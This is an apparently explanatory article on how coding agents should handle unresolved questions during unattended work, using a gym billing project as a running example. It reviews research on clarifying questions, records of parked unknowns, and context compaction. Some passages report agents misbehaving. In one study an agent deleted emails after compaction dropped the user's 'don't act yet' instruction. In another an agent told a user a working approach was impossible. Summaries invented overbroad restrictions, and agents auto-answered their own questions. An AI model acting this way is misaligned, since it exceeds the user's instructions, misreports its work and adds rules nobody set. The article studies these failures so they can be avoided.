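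The manager might go home without answering the question about the old records. Under Codex's rule, the agent then takes the option it recommended, whether the question is about a deletion or the wording of an email. If it had recommended replacing the records, it would have treated the manager's silence as permission to destroy them. When a question involves an irreversible act, the agent should therefore always recommend leaving things as they are.

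Neither tool handles the nightly job's running time well. An agent in plan mode can run existing tests, but it can't time a charging routine that nobody has written. To meet OpenAI's standard, the plan can include the measurement as a step and state what follows from each result. For example, if one pass over the members takes less than six hours, the agent carries on; otherwise, it splits the members into groups and charges them in parallel. Under Spec Kit, marking the running time as "deferred" would normally leave it to the planning phase, when there is still nothing to time.

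Codex aims for a plan that leaves no decisions to the implementer, which suits a manager who will be away while the work is done. But this also pushes the agent to write down an answer to every question, including those nobody can answer yet. Spec Kit lets the agent mark a question as unsettled, but someone then has to remember to settle it.

### What "deferred" leaves out

A useful deferral states who or what test will settle the question, and by when. Spec Kit's label includes neither. It covers both questions for the manager that the agent couldn't ask because of the question limit and technical details that the agent can settle itself while planning. When a high-impact category exceeds the limit, the agent must give a rationale, which may explain which case applies but doesn't have to name anyone. Instead of a deadline, the agent gives a recommendation either to proceed to planning or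 to run the clarify command again after planning.

The labels also apply to whole categories, so "Edge cases: deferred" could hide a question about failed card payments and another about a member who cancels twice.

Another problem is that the agent writes accepted answers into the specification but presents the table of labels in its closing report to the user. The instructions allow exactly one line per accepted answer in the specification's clarifications section, so an unanswered question has no place there. A fresh agent that plans the work from the specification alone has to discover the deferred question again.

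A GitLab request, *chore: improve spec template*, proposes a small improvement to another team's specifications. Authors would tag each open question as blocking or non-blocking, depending on whether implementation can start without an answer. This would separate the refund rule from the receipt wording, but it wouldn't identify who will answer each question.

Codex's assumptions have a related weakness. The implementer can build from "Assumed: no refunds", but the prompt doesn't require a date for checking it. The list can also include only the choices the agent noticed it was making. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's agent Claude Code make 40 small changes to existing Python projects. They then combined the decisions it reported with those found in a separate review of the request and the new code. The same model did the review without seeing the agent's report.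 Of the 262 decisions on the combined list, 116 (44%) came only from the review. The review covered finished code, but an agent that overlooks its own choices there will probably overlook some in a plan too. A second agent could review the plan for unlisted assumptions before the manager leaves on Friday.

### Which missing information matters

Both tools tell the agent to ask about whatever has the most impact, and leave the agent to judge what that is. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to measure that impact. They sorted the information missing from 112 badly specified reports in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 reports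 three times, leaving out different categories. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

To find out which omissions lowered success, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained models to predict success from the categories of information present in each report. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183. Of the other categories they discuss, implementation details came next at 0.098, then expected behaviour at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so they treat this order only as a trend.

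Information also has to be something the person can supply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if its answer was missing from the shortened report but present in the full one. Comparing questions from two models, they found that the answerable ones tended to:

- ask for something the user could share directly, such as an error trace
- ask for a precise value, such as the Python version
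- ask for the smallest useful piece, such as ten lines of code that show the fault
- ask the user to do or observe something, such as running a test.

The unanswerable ones asked, for instance, in what order the program's internal layers ran, or what would happen after a redesign.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write clarifying questions. They first trained it on 3,000 examples, then rewarded it for questions that were specific to the report, not already answered there, answerable by the user, and in the more valuable categories. On 250 new reports, a separate coding agent worked from a simulated user's answers.

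| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report instead of questions | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three tasks, which could easily be chance. The real gain is that it reached that result with 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For one report, GPT-5 nano's questions were all about details already in the text, GPT-5's were all ones the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

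Even so, only about 37% of the questions from CLARITI and from GPT-5 had an answer in the complete report. A real user might know more than the report contains, or less, but at that rate an agent that asked the gym manager five questions would get useful answers to about two.

Without the reward for answerability, success dropped to 24.4%, little better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the coding agent works from. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions only fell from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, and the agent solved 29.6% of the tasks with its questions, so removing the reward must have changed something else about the questions too.

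The order of the categories doesn't apply to the gym, because a service that doesn't exist yet has no error message, but the advice on wording does. "What should our cancellation policy be?" tends to get either a long answer or no real answer. The agent could instead ask, "A member pays on the 1st and cancels on the 10th. Do they get any money back?" The manager has probably dealt with a case like this at the front desk.

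Spec Kit's five-word limit on answers also keeps questions narrow. It works for the nightly job ("before 6 a.m.") but not for a refund rule with exceptions, such as different terms for members who paid for a year. Fixed options have the same problem, so an agent should let the user give an answer it didn't foresee. Recommended options save typing, but they make it easy to say "yes" without thinking. Spec Kit then records the agent's guess as the user's answer, and the record doesn't show that the user barely considered it. For refunds, the agent could leave out the recommendation and make the manager choose.

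### Separating detection from coding

An agent that is busy solving a problem may not notice missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave this job to a second agent and tested the pair on versions of the SWE-bench tasks with information missing. The main agent explored and edited the code, while an intent agent followed its progress and looked for gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

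*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study's June revision, reports that an agent that couldn't ask anything solved 54.8% of the tasks, and one with complete instructions solved 70.4%. The pair of agents therefore closed nearly all of that gap, and the single agent closed about two fifths of it. Another model, Kimi K2.6, improved similarly, from 61.6% to 69.4%, against 72.8% with complete instructions.

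Claude's pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three on each. It solved 76.9% of the rest, nearly the same as an agent that couldn't ask questions (77.6%), so not asking seems to have hurt its results little. Kimi's pair asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, yet its overall success rate was the same as Claude's.

Some of the improvement may also come from the second agent's added computation and from asking questions earlier. The single agent with Claude asked 44% of its questions late in the work, whereas the pair asked 42% early and 43% in the middle.

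The result applies less directly to the gym because those questions came mid-task. The simulated user was always available, but the manager won't be there on Saturday. SWE-Clar's results also favour finishing the questions before coding starts. Two agents could still divide the work at intake. One could read the old script and draft a plan while the other only looks for gaps in the request and the draft, and sends its questions before Friday evening.

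### Requests with several gaps

A request may lack more than one necessary detail, and agents are poor at finding the second. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 419 programming tasks, each made by deleting one, two or three necessary details from a problem with complete instructions. Two doctoral students wrote the question that would recover each detail. The tested model could ask one question per round for up to six rounds, and it got an answer only if GPT-4o judged that its question matched one on the students' list.

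They score the questions with two measures. The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) is higher when a model asks the necessary questions early. A necessary question in round i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) points, so it is worth 1 in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Repeated and unnecessary questions earn nothing. The score is the total divided by the best possible total for that number of rounds. Suppose the gym's agent needs to ask about refunds and the old records, but asks about the colour of the receipt first and those two next. Its score is (0.63 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.69.

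This measure has a blind spot. If the agent asks about refunds and then starts building, it has used one round, and the best possible total for one round is 1. It scores a perfect 1 without ever mentioning the records. The second measure, optimal round adherence (ORA), partly makes up for this by checking the number of rounds:

ORA = exp(−(n − K)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.425K

Here n is the number of rounds used and K is the number needed, counting a final round for the code. The score is 1 when the two are equal and 0.5 when they differ by half of K. The score does not depend on what the questions were about.

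The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average. The table shows four of the models in the test.

| Model | Questions asked | TKQR | Solved after asking | Solved with complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |

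Only Gemini asked more questions than it needed to, and many of them didn't address the missing details. When a task lacked two details, the best model found both only 8% of the time. Letting Claude reason at length before replying didn't help, because it then asked slightly fewer questions.

These models are no longer current, but the newer ones in the CONTRA study had similar trouble. With an ordinary prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions addressed a gap, but together they covered only 15% of the gaps. The study also retested Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents. Across four models, the pair covered an average of 23.6% of the gaps, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary prompt. The pair's advantage was large on SWE-bench but small on short programming problems.

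CONTRA, the method that the study introduces, chooses questions by comparing programs. The agent first lists as many questions as it can and removes any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it invents two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably produce different output. It then asks the questions it kept one at a time, reconsidering the list after each reply. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA covered 38% of the gaps, and 45% of its questions addressed a gap.

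For the gym, the agent would write small cancellation routines with and without refunds and run them on a member who leaves on the 10th. The outputs would differ, so the agent would keep the refund question. But two wordings of the receipt would also produce different outputs. The comparison can confirm that an answer changes the software, and the agent still has to work out how much the change matters.

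Better questions made little difference to the finished programs. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5's questions covered 37% of the gaps, up from 15%, but its success rate rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. In the earlier benchmark, Claude asked far fewer questions than DeepSeek, yet both lost roughly eleven points from the missing details. One likely reason is that a capable model can guess many of the details. The problems are also public, so some models may have seen the complete versions during training, as ClarifyCodeBench acknowledges. These results therefore give little reason to skip asking about the gym's refund policy, which no model has seen.

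### A fixed limit on questions

For a time, Spec Kit's instructions set two limits on the number of questions, five in one line and ten in another. GitHub changed the ten to five in version 0.1.13 and described the change as fixing a conflict.

A limit on questions protects the person's time and makes the agent prioritize. *HiL-Bench*, a benchmark of when agents ask for help, gives an extreme example of what can happen without one. An agent faces five obstacles that only a person can clear, and asks 50 questions to discover four of them. It scores 14.5% on a measure that combines coverage with precision. A limit also caps the harm when an agent misjudges how much its questions are worth, as the agents in Dong and colleagues' experiment seem to have done when questions were expensive.

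Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve the work. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. Similarly, removing CONTRA's selection step in a test with GPT-5-mini raised the coverage of gaps only from 34.6% to 36.7%, but reduced the share of questions that addressed a gap from 36.2% to 21.0%.

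However, selection also drops useful questions. Across the four models, the full list of surviving questions covered 50% of the gaps, while the questions CONTRA actually asked covered 38%. No task had more than three gaps, so five questions were always enough to cover them. The agent missed gaps that the full list covered because it chose the wrong questions or stopped too soon. With so few gaps per task, the benchmark can't show what happens when six questions matter.

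The gym project could easily have six unknowns. Besides refunds and the old records, the agent may need to know whether the old script will keep running for a while, what happens when a card payment fails, whether members on a medical pause still pay, and by what hour the nightly job must finish. Spec Kit's agent ranks these by impact × uncertainty, but the instructions don't define either scale. If the agent judges impact by how much of the software depends on the answer, the question about the old records comes last and the limit excludes it, even though a mistake with those records is the one that nobody can repair.

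The agent must flag the omission as deferred, and the manager can run the command again and answer five more questions. But the instructions also forbid the agent from revealing queued questions. A manager in a hurry may answer the fifth question and leave before seeing the report that mentions a sixth. The agent could avoid this by saying at the start how many questions it has and which ones can't wait.

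Another way around the limit is to pack several questions into one, which saves the user no effort. For example, GPT-5 nano responded to a bug report with a question that covered the user's build process, commands, settings and scripts.

It makes more sense to limit questions by their value. If each extra question in Friday's message takes the manager three minutes, the agent should ask a sixth one that has a 30% chance of preventing two hours of rework, because it would save 36 minutes on average. By the same test, the agent should leave out a question about the receipt's colour even if it has asked only two others. Since agents estimate these values badly, five questions is still a reasonable point at which to stop and reconsider the list. Questions about irreversible acts shouldn't count towards the five unless the agent can postpone the act, as it can with the old records.

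## Recording a parked unknown so that it is settled in time

When the gym's agent starts work on Friday night, it knows that the nightly billing job must finish by 6 a.m., but not whether it will. The agent parks that unknown and returns to it on Saturday, several tasks later. By then it may have lost most of its memory of Friday, or another agent may have taken over, so the record it writes on Friday has to make sense to a reader who knows nothing else about the project.

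### What the record contains

A usable record has six entries:

- the unknown, worded as a question with a definite answer
- the default and the reason for it
- the parts of the work that depend on it
- the person or test that can settle it
- the decision deadline, which the agent takes from its plan
- any event that should reopen the question after someone has settled it.

To judge whether the default still holds, a later reader needs to know the reason for it. If the agent wrote only "one pass is fast enough", the reader couldn't tell whether it had timed the job or guessed. The list of work that depends on the default shows what to redo if the default is wrong.

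This is the full record for the nightly job, with invented figures:

| Entry | Nightly billing job |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Can the job charge all 24,000 members, one after another, between midnight and 6 a.m.? |
| Default and reason | Yes. In the old script's logs, the provider takes about 0.6 seconds to process a charge, and 24,000 × 0.6 seconds is 4 hours. This is the agent's estimate. The 6 a.m. limit came from the manager on Friday. |
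| Work that depends on it | Retries after failed payments, the failure report, restarting after a crash |
| What can settle it | A timed trial on 1,000 members in the provider's test mode, which moves no money. If the full list would take less than 5 hours, keep the default. Otherwise, split the members into groups and charge the groups in parallel. |
| Decision deadline | Saturday noon, before the agent starts on retries |
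| Reopen if | The chain passes 30,000 members, or a real run takes more than 5 hours |

The five-hour threshold leaves an hour for retries. At 0.6 seconds each, 30,000 members would take exactly five hours.

### The trial and its result

On Saturday morning, the agent copies the member records and gets the charging routine working. A full pass would take most of the day, so it picks 1,000 members at random from the copy and charges them in test mode. The trial takes 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. At that rate, the full list would take 30,000 seconds, and the job would finish at 8:20 a.m. The earlier estimate was too low because the old logs timed only the charge, while the new routine first has to ask the provider for the member's saved card.

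The record already includes instructions for this case, so the agent doesn't need the manager. It divides the members into four groups, charges the groups at the same time, and repeats the trial. This time 1,000 members take 340 seconds, so the full list would take 2 hours and 16 minutes.

The agent then updates its plan, adding a task for dividing the list and revising the three tasks that depend on the answer. Retries will run separately in each group, and the failure report will combine the results of all four. The job will also record each successful charge as it happens, so that restarting one group after a crash doesn't charge anyone twice. The agent hasn't written any of this code yet, so it has nothing to rewrite.

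Finally, the agent replaces the default in the record with the result and updates the events that reopen the question. With four groups, five hours is enough for about 53,000 members, so the threshold of 30,000 is out of date. The limit on real runs stays at five hours because the provider's test mode may be faster or slower than its live system, and the agent can't know which until the first real night.

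### "To be determined"

Engineers had rules for gaps in a specification long before coding agents existed. IEEE 830, a guide to writing software requirements, treats a document as incomplete if it contains any "to be determined" (TBD) entries. According to TMS Outsource's *What Is IEEE 830 in Software Development?*, the guide allows such entries temporarily if each one gives the reason for the gap, the step that will close it and the person responsible for that step. The guide's successor is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and ISO is reviewing a draft of its third edition.

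Under the IEEE 830 rule, the nightly job's entry might read: "Running time: TBD, because the charging routine doesn't exist yet. The agent will measure it." This entry gives no default value and no date for settling the real one. A team can sometimes wait for a missing value, but an unattended agent needs a value to build with. A NASA requirements checklist comes closer, advising engineers to keep TBDs to a minimum and to prefer a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved", recorded with its rationale, what would settle it, who will do that and by when.

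NASA also treats more than ten unresolved entries in a software requirements document as a sign of risk. This threshold doesn't adjust for the document's length, but an agent that has parked a dozen unknowns should probably still ask the manager a few more questions before starting.

### Signs that an assumption is failing

These rules cover how to close an entry, but not what to do if the answer later stops being true. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed a method for this at RAND, a research institute, for the US Army's long-range plans (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those whose failure would change the plan significantly. They then work out which of these could plausibly fail in the period the plan covers.

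For each vulnerable assumption, the planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that it is becoming more or less vulnerable. They also look for shaping actions, which usually help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In the gym's case, the signposts are the number of members and how long a real run takes. A shaping action would be to ask the provider for a faster way to look up saved cards. A hedging action would be to write the charging routine so that it accepts any list of members, so the agent could run it on a quarter of them as easily as on all of them.

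Dewar and colleagues found it hard to define unambiguous signposts. One exercise involved a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not prove that this had happened, and even several might not. The gym's signpost should therefore be specific, such as "a run took more than five hours" rather than "the job seems slow". Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost. At the gym, the agent will have finished its work by the time real charges begin, so the job should time itself and email the manager if it runs too long.

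A signpost can be an event rather than a number. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a costly platform in the Troll gas field on the assumption that gas prices would hold. That depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners thought a reforming Soviet government could bring the agreement to an end, so they identified people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

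Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. A coding agent can write a signpost in one line, so signposts are worthwhile even if they prevent only a few surprises.

### Keeping several designs open

An agent can keep track of what would be true under every remaining answer instead of building on a single default. Michalis Famelis, Marsha Chechik and colleagues developed a formal way to do this in papers on partial models, published from 2012 onwards. *Execution of Partial State Machine Models* (2021) cites several of them. A partial model is one diagram of a design in which some parts are marked "maybe", and a logical formula defines which combinations of those parts are allowed.

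Suppose the nightly job has three uncertain parts: a single pass (S), parallel groups (G) and a step that merges the groups' reports (M). The formula is

(S or G, but not both) and (M if and only if G)

This allows two of the eight combinations, S alone or G with M. A program can then check a property against both designs at once. "The job records every successful charge" can be true of both, so the agent can write that code before the trial. "The provider never receives two requests at the same time" is true of the single pass but not of the groups, so the program returns "maybe", and the agent shouldn't build anything that relies on that property.

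The saving is greater in bigger designs. Ten independent yes-or-no choices lead to 1,024 possible designs, but the partial model needs only ten marks and a formula. However, the method requires a formal model of the software, which few people would build for a 21-minute trial. An agent can do a rougher version by checking, before it builds on a default, whether the new code would also work under the alternative.

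### How Rust closes its open questions

The developers of the programming language Rust discuss major changes in written proposals, and the proposal template has a section for unresolved questions. In it, the author separately lists the questions to settle before the developers accept the proposal, the parked unknowns to settle during implementation, and related issues outside the proposal's scope.

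Once the developers accept a proposal, they open a tracking issue, a web page where they record progress. Rust's *Tracking Issue* form includes a checklist for all of the proposal's unresolved questions, "to ensure they are not forgotten". Detailed discussion of a question belongs on a separate page, which keeps the list readable. In the meantime, the feature is available only to programmers who switch it on.

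Making the feature available to everyone requires a stabilization report. Rust's *Stabilization report template* requires the report's author to state which questions the proposal left open and how the developers have answered them. The author must also explain which later changes to the language the feature would rule out, which FIXME notes remain in its code, and why they can stay.

The developers therefore see the list again just before the step that is hardest to reverse, since other people's programs will rely on the feature soon afterwards. The templates don't show how carefully anyone fills them in, and they don't set deadlines, so a question can stay open for years while the feature stays switched off by default. That wouldn't work for the billing job's retries, which the agent has to write on Saturday afternoon.

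For the gym, the equivalent of stabilization is the first real charge. In its handover report on Monday, the agent should list every unknown it parked and state how each was settled or that it is still open. The agent can also program the service to block charges to real cards while any unknown that affects payments is open.

### OpenAI's execution plans

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) provides a template for an execution plan that Codex writes and keeps updating during long runs. OpenAI reports that a very similar template enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt, but does not compare this with runs without such a plan.

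The plan must be complete enough for an agent to restart from it without any other memory of the project. Its decision log gives each decision with its rationale, date and author. A section for surprises and discoveries lists observations with brief evidence, such as test output. After the gym's trial, the agent would enter the 1,250 seconds as a discovery and the switch to four groups as a decision.

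OpenAI also recommends using prototyping milestones for risky changes. The agent labels a piece of work as a prototype, describes how to run it, and states the criteria for keeping or discarding it. The timed trial would fit this format well.

However, the template has no section for open questions. OpenAI tells the agent to "resolve ambiguities autonomously" and to go on to the next milestone without asking the user what to do. This keeps an unattended run moving, and it suits decisions such as the wording of the receipt. For the refund rule, the agent would write an entry like "Decision: no refunds. Rationale: matches the old script." Apart from the author's name, that entry looks the same as a decision the manager made, and it contains no reminder to ask on Monday.

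A decision log records the reasons for choices that nobody regarded as open, and it can list the options the agent rejected so that a later agent doesn't try them again. A list of open questions usually has none of this, but it shows immediately what is still undecided, including matters on which the agent hasn't made even a provisional decision. With only a log, a reader would have to go through every entry and guess which decisions were provisional. The agent can connect the two by numbering its parked unknowns and citing the number in the log entry that settles each one.

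### Notes that nobody reopens

Programmers often park problems in comments that begin with "TODO" or "FIXME". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, because the programmer admits in writing to a shortcut that someone should fix later.

Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, traced 18,953 comments admitting technical debt in nine projects. Developers had removed only 38% of them, with the share ranging from 15% to 59% between projects. Averaged across the nine projects, the removed comments had a mean lifetime of 690 days and a median of 279. Earlier studies of open-source software cited in the paper found removal rates of about 40% to 91% and median lifetimes of 18 to 173 days.

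These numbers measure neglect only roughly. A program identified the comments and will have made mistakes, and developers have had less time to deal with recent ones. The lifetimes also exclude comments that are still there. But even a median of 18 days is far too long for a question the agent must settle by Saturday noon.

A comment can also disappear without anyone settling the matter. *Wait For It* (2019) cites a finding by Zampetti and colleagues that 20% to 50% of self-admitted debt disappears by accident, when developers delete the whole class or method around it. In the paper's own sample, about 5% of the comments described work that was waiting for something, such as certain methods becoming available elsewhere in the code. Such a comment resembles a record with a reopening event, and a program can check for the event if it is specific enough.

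The location of a note matters too. Melin and colleagues tried to trace 5,084 admissions of debt from issue trackers, where developers discuss planned work, to related notes closer to the code. For 79%, they found no related note outside the tracker, and they traced only 17 admissions all the way to a comment in the code. Their method doesn't establish that linked notes concern the same problem, so the true number could be lower. If the gym's record exists only in the plan, a programmer who edits the charging routine next year probably won't see it. The agent should therefore put a short comment with the record's number beside the default.

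A TODO comment doesn't ensure that anyone returns to it. The agent can instead make the trial a task in its plan and require the trial's result before starting on retries. It can also write a test that fails if the record is still open after the deadline.

### Defaults that turn into rules

People can also forget that a default was provisional. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes organizations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions behind it. The assumptions disappear into standard procedures and can become "unchallengeable" because everyone accepts them.

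With agents, this can happen within hours. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent's software compacts the older history, which means replacing it with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all work this way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and each new summary builds on the previous one.

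Some summaries contain rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) checked agents' handoff summaries for policies that the history didn't support. With the default prompt, at most about 7% of summaries contained one. Of 18 cases that it examined more closely, 14 were restrictions that the agent had made too broad. In the gym's project, the manager might say on Friday, "Don't refund anyone this weekend, we're still testing." A summary that shortens this to "The chain does not give refunds" turns a temporary precaution into a policy.

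Once a guess is in a summary, the agent tends to treat it as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the earlier output and another three contradicted it. Because this analysis covered only failures, it can't show how often an unsupported entry is harmless, but it is still a good reason to give the source of everything in a record. The nightly job's record marks the four hours as the agent's estimate and the 6 a.m. limit as the manager's requirement.

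### Instructions and decisions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove an instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until they told it to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, they prompted it to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary. When they repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The gym's old member records would be at similar risk if the manager's instruction to keep them existed only in Friday's conversation.

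In larger tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller loss in real coding sessions, where 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next summary. Wang and colleagues' figure is probably too pessimistic for a coding project, because they typically placed one sentence at the start of a very long, largely unrelated history and mostly used smaller models.

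In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover a feature's description from the files it has already written, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which they rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

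An agent can lose its own decisions in the same way. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, investigated a session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. After the first compaction, it built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction:

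| What happened to the history | Runs in which the agent kept to its decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Default summary | 13 of 35 |
| A popular add-on that shortens the history without a model | 12 of 35 |
| Woolford and Suzuki's own method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word | 24 of 35 |

GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, did no better with the default summary. When it continued the same session, it kept to the decision in none of 20 runs, because every summary described the investigation as finished and unsuccessful. With a version of Woolford and Suzuki's method, it kept to the decision in 14 of 20 runs.

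All of these runs come from a single session, and the agent stated the decision only in its private reasoning, which the default summarizer doesn't receive. Woolford and Suzuki didn't test whether writing the decision in a file would have saved it. But a parked unknown is also a decision that hasn't yet led to any code, so the agent shouldn't rely on a summary to preserve it.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy for lost instructions. A small model reads each of the user's messages, copies any lasting instruction into a separate list, and adds the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, the remedy raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

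Saving the whole history to a file seems to help less. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file, task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the agents remembered more of their instructions. Still, an agent has to realize something is missing before it will search a long file for it.

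The gym's agent should therefore keep its parked unknowns and the manager's instructions in one short file, and read it after every compaction and before every task. An agent that takes over on Sunday can start from the same file. The file should quote the manager's instructions word for word, because a paraphrase of "leave the old records alone until I've spoken to the accountant" could easily drop the condition or reduce it to "until Monday".

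## Questions that arise when nobody is there to answer

Even after a careful round of questions on Friday, some will come up over the weekend. The agent may notice a gap only when it reaches the relevant code, or a question left until later may reach its deadline before anyone has settled it. Suppose the agent forgot to ask whether it may overwrite the old member records. It realizes this at 10 a.m. on Saturday, after copying them into the new database. The manager will be back at 9 a.m. on Monday, 47 hours later.

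### Stopping, guessing or working around the gap

The agent can stop and wait, proceed on a default, work on tasks that don't depend on the answer, or queue the question for Monday's handover. Proceeding on a default appears twice in the table because the result depends entirely on which default the agent uses.

| Choice on Saturday | Old member records | Rest of the weekend's work |
|---|---|---|
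| Stop and wait | Safe | None for 47 hours, though five remaining tasks don't need the answer |
| Proceed on the default "overwrite them" | Lost, unless a backup works | Finished |
| Proceed on the default "leave them alone" | Safe | Finished, except for the overwrite |
| Work on independent tasks | Safe | Five tasks finished, then the same choice again on Sunday evening |
| Queue the question for Monday | Safe | Depends on what the agent does in the meantime |

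For the records, the agent should write the question into its handover notes, postpone the overwrite until Monday and finish everything else. The manager can then answer the question before the agent overwrites anything.

A forgotten question about refunds is harder to work around. Four of the five remaining tasks depend on the refund rule, so by about 2 p.m. on Saturday the agent has little work left that doesn't depend on it. Waiting until Monday would take 43 hours and, on the earlier estimates, save an average of 2.4 hours of rework. It is better for the agent to put "no refunds" in a single function, build on it, and queue the question. But an idle agent costs almost nothing, so if the chain doesn't need the service for another two weeks, losing the weekend may not matter, and waiting is reasonable if the default would be tedious to undo.

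Many tools stop by default when they have a question. In Claude Code, a clarifying question pauses the work until someone answers, according to Anthropic's documentation. In October 2026, Anthropic extended idle compaction to more versions of Claude Code. This feature summarizes a very long conversation that the user has left idle, and the agent may then continue from the summary. An agent that stops on Saturday could therefore get its answer on Monday after losing some of the details that made it ask. Before it stops, it should write down the full question, what it has already checked, and what each answer would change.

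### The dispute over Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code asks questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows the user a few options. Anthropic released version 2.1.198 on 1 July 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), this version added controls for detecting that the user is away from the keyboard. If the user didn't reply within 60 seconds, the agent now chose for itself and carried on.

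nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, gives further details. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the question looked like one that would wait. If the user had answered part of a longer question and then stepped away, the tool submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. The timer did not apply to permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a particular action. Anthropic had not mentioned the change in its release notes. Most of these details come from one developer's reading of the program, reported second-hand.

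*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reports that the agent answered its own question three times in one day while the writer was still thinking. The post is dated 9 July, after Anthropic had changed the default back, so the writer may have been using an older version.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, explained on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the timer was a response to users' complaints that the question tool was unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Thariq had not designed the tool as a safety check but acknowledged that some users relied on it as one, apologized, and wrote that the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog.

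Other people in the same discussion described both problems. One left the agent on what should have been hours of work and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Another turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in product documentation, and the agent moved on before they turned back. These individual reports show that both failures happen, but not how often.

Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. According to the release note, questions no longer continue automatically by default, but users can opt into a timeout. The settings reference from late November lists the default as "never", with alternatives of 60 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes. If the timer runs out, the tool submits whatever options the user had already selected. Only the user or their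 organization can set the timer, so a downloaded project can't turn it on. On 9 November, Anthropic also made the tool reject responses from other programs that set an undocumented timeout field.

OpenAI's Codex, like Anthropic's product, has a 60-second timer on some of its plan-mode questions, according to Mercer (2026) in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*. At the end of July, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to disable it.

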